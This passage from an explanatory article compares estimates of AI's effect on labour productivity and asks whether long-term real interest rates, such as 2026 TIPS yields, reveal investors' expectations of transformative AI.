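Other economists have estimated AI's effect with calculations instead of surveys, and Karger and colleagues cite two examples. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania used the Penn Wharton Budget Model to estimate that AI will make productivity and GDP 1.5% higher by 2035 and 3.7% higher by 2075. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth for ten years in the countries most exposed to it.

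The table converts these figures and the economists' survey answers into extra labour productivity growth. For the survey, "extra" means growth above the 2.0% that the median economist expected if AI progress was slow, so it leaves out whatever AI adds in that scenario.

| Estimate | Period | Extra growth per year (points) | Gain if it lasted ten years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Penn Wharton | 2025–2035 | 0.15 | 1.5% |
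| Penn Wharton | 2035–2075 | 0.05 | 0.5% |
| OECD | Ten years | 0.4–1.3 | 4–14% |
| Surveyed economists, overall | 2045–2049 | 0.5 | 5% |
| Surveyed economists, rapid scenario | 2025–2029 | 1.2 | 13% |
| Surveyed economists, rapid scenario | 2045–2049 | 2.0 | 22% |

Penn Wharton estimates a mostly one-time gain, with AI adding about a third as much per year after 2035 as before. The surveyed economists expect AI's effect to grow. Their overall figure for the late 2040s matches Cowen's guess of half a point and falls within the OECD's range. Differences of a few tenths of a point between these rows mean little because the survey answers aren't fully consistent. For 2025–2029, for example, the median economist expected the same productivity growth overall as in the slow scenario, but half a point more GDP growth.

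### Interest rates as a forecast

A person who expects to be ten times richer in fifteen years has little reason to save now and would rather borrow. If most people expected this, there would be many borrowers and few lenders, and interest rates would rise until enough people were willing to lend. People who expected AI to kill everyone would also see little point in saving. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish proposed using this as a test of what investors believe. (Halperin is also a co-author of the survey.)

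The test uses the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation. In a standard model, economists write it as:

r = ρ + γ × g + m

Here ρ is people's impatience, g is the growth rate of consumption per person, m is the yearly risk of extinction, and γ is how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If γ is 1, a rise in expected growth from 2% to 30% raises the real interest rate by 28 percentage points, and a higher γ makes the increase larger.

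In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) found that GDP in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada tended to grow faster over the next 10 to 20 years when long-term real interest rates were high. They found a similar link using inflation forecasts from 89 countries. However, inflation-linked bonds have existed for only a few decades, so there are few separate 20-year periods to compare, and none included explosive growth. Share prices would be a worse test, because fast growth raises companies' future profits but also makes investors value distant profits less.

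When Chow and colleagues first made the argument, real interest rates at 30- to 50-year horizons were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly wrong.

The test detects a confident expectation of explosive growth much better than a belief that it has a modest chance of happening. Suppose investors see a probability p that a bond's payment in T years will be worth almost nothing to its owner, because AI has either made them very rich or killed them. The bond's yearly yield then rises by about −ln(1 − p) ÷ T. For a 30-year bond, a 10% chance adds only 0.35 percentage points, a 50% chance adds 2.3 and a 90% chance adds 7.7. Even if all investors put 14% on an explosion within 30 years, the yield would rise by only half a point, which is easy to miss among its other movements.

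### What rates show in 2026

Real rates are no longer low. The US government sells inflation-linked bonds, called TIPS, whose yields directly measure long-term real rates. The 30-year real rate fell to a low of −0.44% in November 2021 (Multpl's *30 Year Real Interest Rate*, 2026). By mid-July 2026 it was 3.05%, the highest since the government resumed selling 30-year TIPS in 2010 (Advisor Perspectives' *3% Real TIPS Yields*, 2026). An auction on 20 August gave a real yield of 2.973% (TIPS Watch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%*, 2026). The 10-year real yield also rose, from 1.843% in November 2025 (TIPS Watch's *10-year TIPS reopening auction gets real yield of 1.843%*, 2025) to 2.50% at the end of July 2026.

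A real rate of 3% rules out a widespread, confident belief in explosive growth, but it is weak evidence about whether investors see a smaller chance of it. The 30-year real rate has averaged 1.14%, according to Multpl. If that were the normal level and AI explained the whole rise since, the formula above would put the chance of explosive growth within 30 years at about 42%, but if 3% is normal, the chance would be zero. Neither assumption is safe, since 30-year real yields reached 4.40% between 1998 and 2001, when few investors can have expected growth of 30% a year.

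The rise in real yields may also have more ordinary causes. TIPS Watch attributes most of the 2026 rise to an inflation shock, which can raise real yields if investors expect the central bank to respond with higher interest rates. Investors do not seem to expect high inflation to last for decades. DoubleLine's *The parallel rise in real and nominal yields* puts the yield on ordinary 30-year government bonds at 5.17% when the real yield was nearly 3%, a gap of only a little over two points. Heavy borrowing to build data centres could also raise real rates, even if the data centres never speed up growth.

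### Could good news about AI lower rates?

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi (2026) tried to separate AI from these other forces by studying how bond yields moved around 30 release dates for new AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Under the simple model, yields should have risen if good news about AI made investors expect faster growth. Instead they fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

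In the simple model, this would mean investors expected slower growth, more uncertainty or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome. Andrews and Farboodi also discuss models in which yields fall while expected growth rises. AI might enrich people who own shares while workers, fearing for their wages, save more in safe bonds, or faster growth might improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. The bond data can't show which explanation is right. The effect can't be the main influence on rates, since real yields in 2026 were at their highest in many years despite those releases.

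Caleb Maresca's model uses the first of these mechanisms. In the version described by Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. In Maresca's earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), people compete for wealth before AI arrives, and interest rates rise instead. Economists therefore can't be sure whether expecting transformative AI should raise or lower interest rates.

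Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) makes a different objection, that economic growth "is not really one thing". If growth only means more of the same goods, people who will soon have plenty have little reason to save. But if AI is likely to produce something new and expensive, such as a treatment for ageing, they may save more to afford it.

Investors could also be wrong. Many people in Silicon Valley expect much faster growth, and in the Mercatus Center podcast *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (March 2026), Halperin was still discussing why interest rates did not reflect this. Someone who is sure that markets are wrong can bet on higher rates, but the bet may lose money for years before it pays off. If AI then makes everyone rich, the winnings will matter much less to them. The few investors who expect explosive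 growth therefore have only a weak incentive to bet enough to move interest rates.
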